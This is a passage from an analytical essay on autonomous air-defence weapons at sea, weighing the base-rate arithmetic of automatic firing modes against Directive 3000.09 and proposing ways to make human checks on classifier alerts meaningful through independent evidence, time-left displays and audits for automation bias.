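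Ramos opposes letting machines decide whom to kill in ground combat, but accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, in the open ocean and in orderly airspace, where there is less to confuse them. The real alarms examined earlier suggest that this concession is too generous, because a crew may not know whose aircraft it is facing even when a sensor has a clear view of it. There were airliners in the sky near Bandar Abbas and Tehran, and returning jets over the Red Sea.

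#### The case for automatic modes

An article in War on the Rocks defends autonomous weapons on the ground that people exercise judgment when they authorise a weapon, before they deploy it. It argues that the phrase human "in the loop" implies continuous oversight, which even existing conventional weapons don't have. It adds that American forces may have to fight in the Pacific without reliable communications, and that Directive 3000.09 does not ban any type of autonomous weapon outright.

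The calculations support part of this argument. When there is no time for a useful check, requiring approval for every shot only delays the defence. The main decision is then whether to switch on the automatic mode, which depends heavily on the base rate of threats. If every alert arrives with two shots left, firing on all of them is better than never firing only when more than about 0.6 percent of contacts are threats.

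If 0.1 percent of 10,000 contacts were missiles, an automatic mode would engage about 200 harmless contacts and nine or ten missiles. The expected loss would be about 205 with the mode on and 40 with it off. If 2 percent were missiles, the expected loss would be about 304 with the mode on and 800 with it off. An officer may therefore be right to switch it on during an attack, but leaving it on after the attack ends and airliners return could be a serious mistake.

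People who exercise judgment only before deployment can't respond to such a change, and having an officer approve each shot doesn't help if the officer has no information to add. A better test of any rule is whether somebody with relevant information had a real opportunity to stop a mistaken engagement, either by refusing a shot or by switching the system off. The waiver in Directive 3000.09 instead depends on how fast the attack is and what the system protects, and it includes no condition about how many civilian aircraft are nearby.

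On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drawing up international rules on autonomous weapons over the next two years. They left open whether the rules would be binding, as The Science Diplomat (2026) reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*.

### Making the check useful

A navy can set thresholds in advance for which alerts need a second look, which justify firing at once and which don't justify firing at all, so that the captain doesn't have to do the arithmetic during an alert. But a rule written for a base rate of 1 percent will authorise many wrongful shots if the true rate is 0.1 percent. The authority to fire on an alert should therefore expire after a set period unless someone with current information about the air traffic renews it.

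**A display of time left.** An officer who doesn't know when the last useful shot must be fired has good reason to decide early. A display could show whether another check would lose a chance to fire, which is more helpful than the time to impact. It would have to assume the fastest missile consistent with the track and show how uncertain the estimate is. A running countdown could do harm by adding to the pressure the officer feels, so a navy should test it against a simpler message, such as "time for one check", before installing either.

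The human check should use independent evidence that can be right when the classifier is wrong, such as a camera image, a radio reply or a call to another ship that is tracking the traffic independently. A second screen showing the same track isn't independent evidence.

Starting the human check before the alert arrives also helps. Suppose a second officer judges each contact from separate evidence, without seeing the machine's label, and has an answer ready when the classifier finishes at 17 seconds. The crew then benefits from the check without losing a shot. Its expected loss falls from 0.71 to 0.49 at a base rate of 1 percent, and from 0.69 to 0.64 at 2 percent. The check is now worthwhile even in the case where the crew previously had no time for it.

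Hua and colleagues cite earlier face-matching research in which statistically combining separate human and machine judgments gave better results than either alone. This is encouraging because their own participants did worse than the machine when they decided for themselves how to use its advice. On a ship, however, watching every contact this way would take many people, so a navy might do it only for contacts near an airline route or a friendly aircraft's path home.

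An officer can judge an alert better if the display shows what triggered it, for example "low altitude, no identification reply", instead of a confidence score. The officer may know that the identification system is faulty, which the classifier does not take into account. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that showing people the basis for a recommendation helped them use it correctly, while information about the automation's confidence did not. However, the participants were choosing between plans and had more time than a captain facing a missile, who would also lose seconds reading the explanation.

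A navy can audit its officers' checks with many simulated alerts, showing the same contact to different officers with the machine's label reversed for some of them. If officers accept the label whatever the other evidence shows, the check is worthless. The false alerts should be errors the classifier actually makes, because obvious planted mistakes would make the officers look better at catching errors than they are.

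The number of alerts needed depends on how well officers tell real alerts from false ones. If they approve 80 percent of real alerts and 20 percent of false ones, about ten of each would usually be enough to detect the difference. If they approve 50 and 40 percent, roughly the rates in the face-matching task when participants had disagreed with the machine, the navy would need nearly 400 of each. The navy should also vary the time left, as in the earlier tests of officers.

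Practice with a faulty machine may make officers more alert. A review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. But an officer who has seen hundreds of planted false alerts may start to distrust real ones. The navy should therefore also tell officers how often alerts are false at sea, and check that their approvals change when that rate does.
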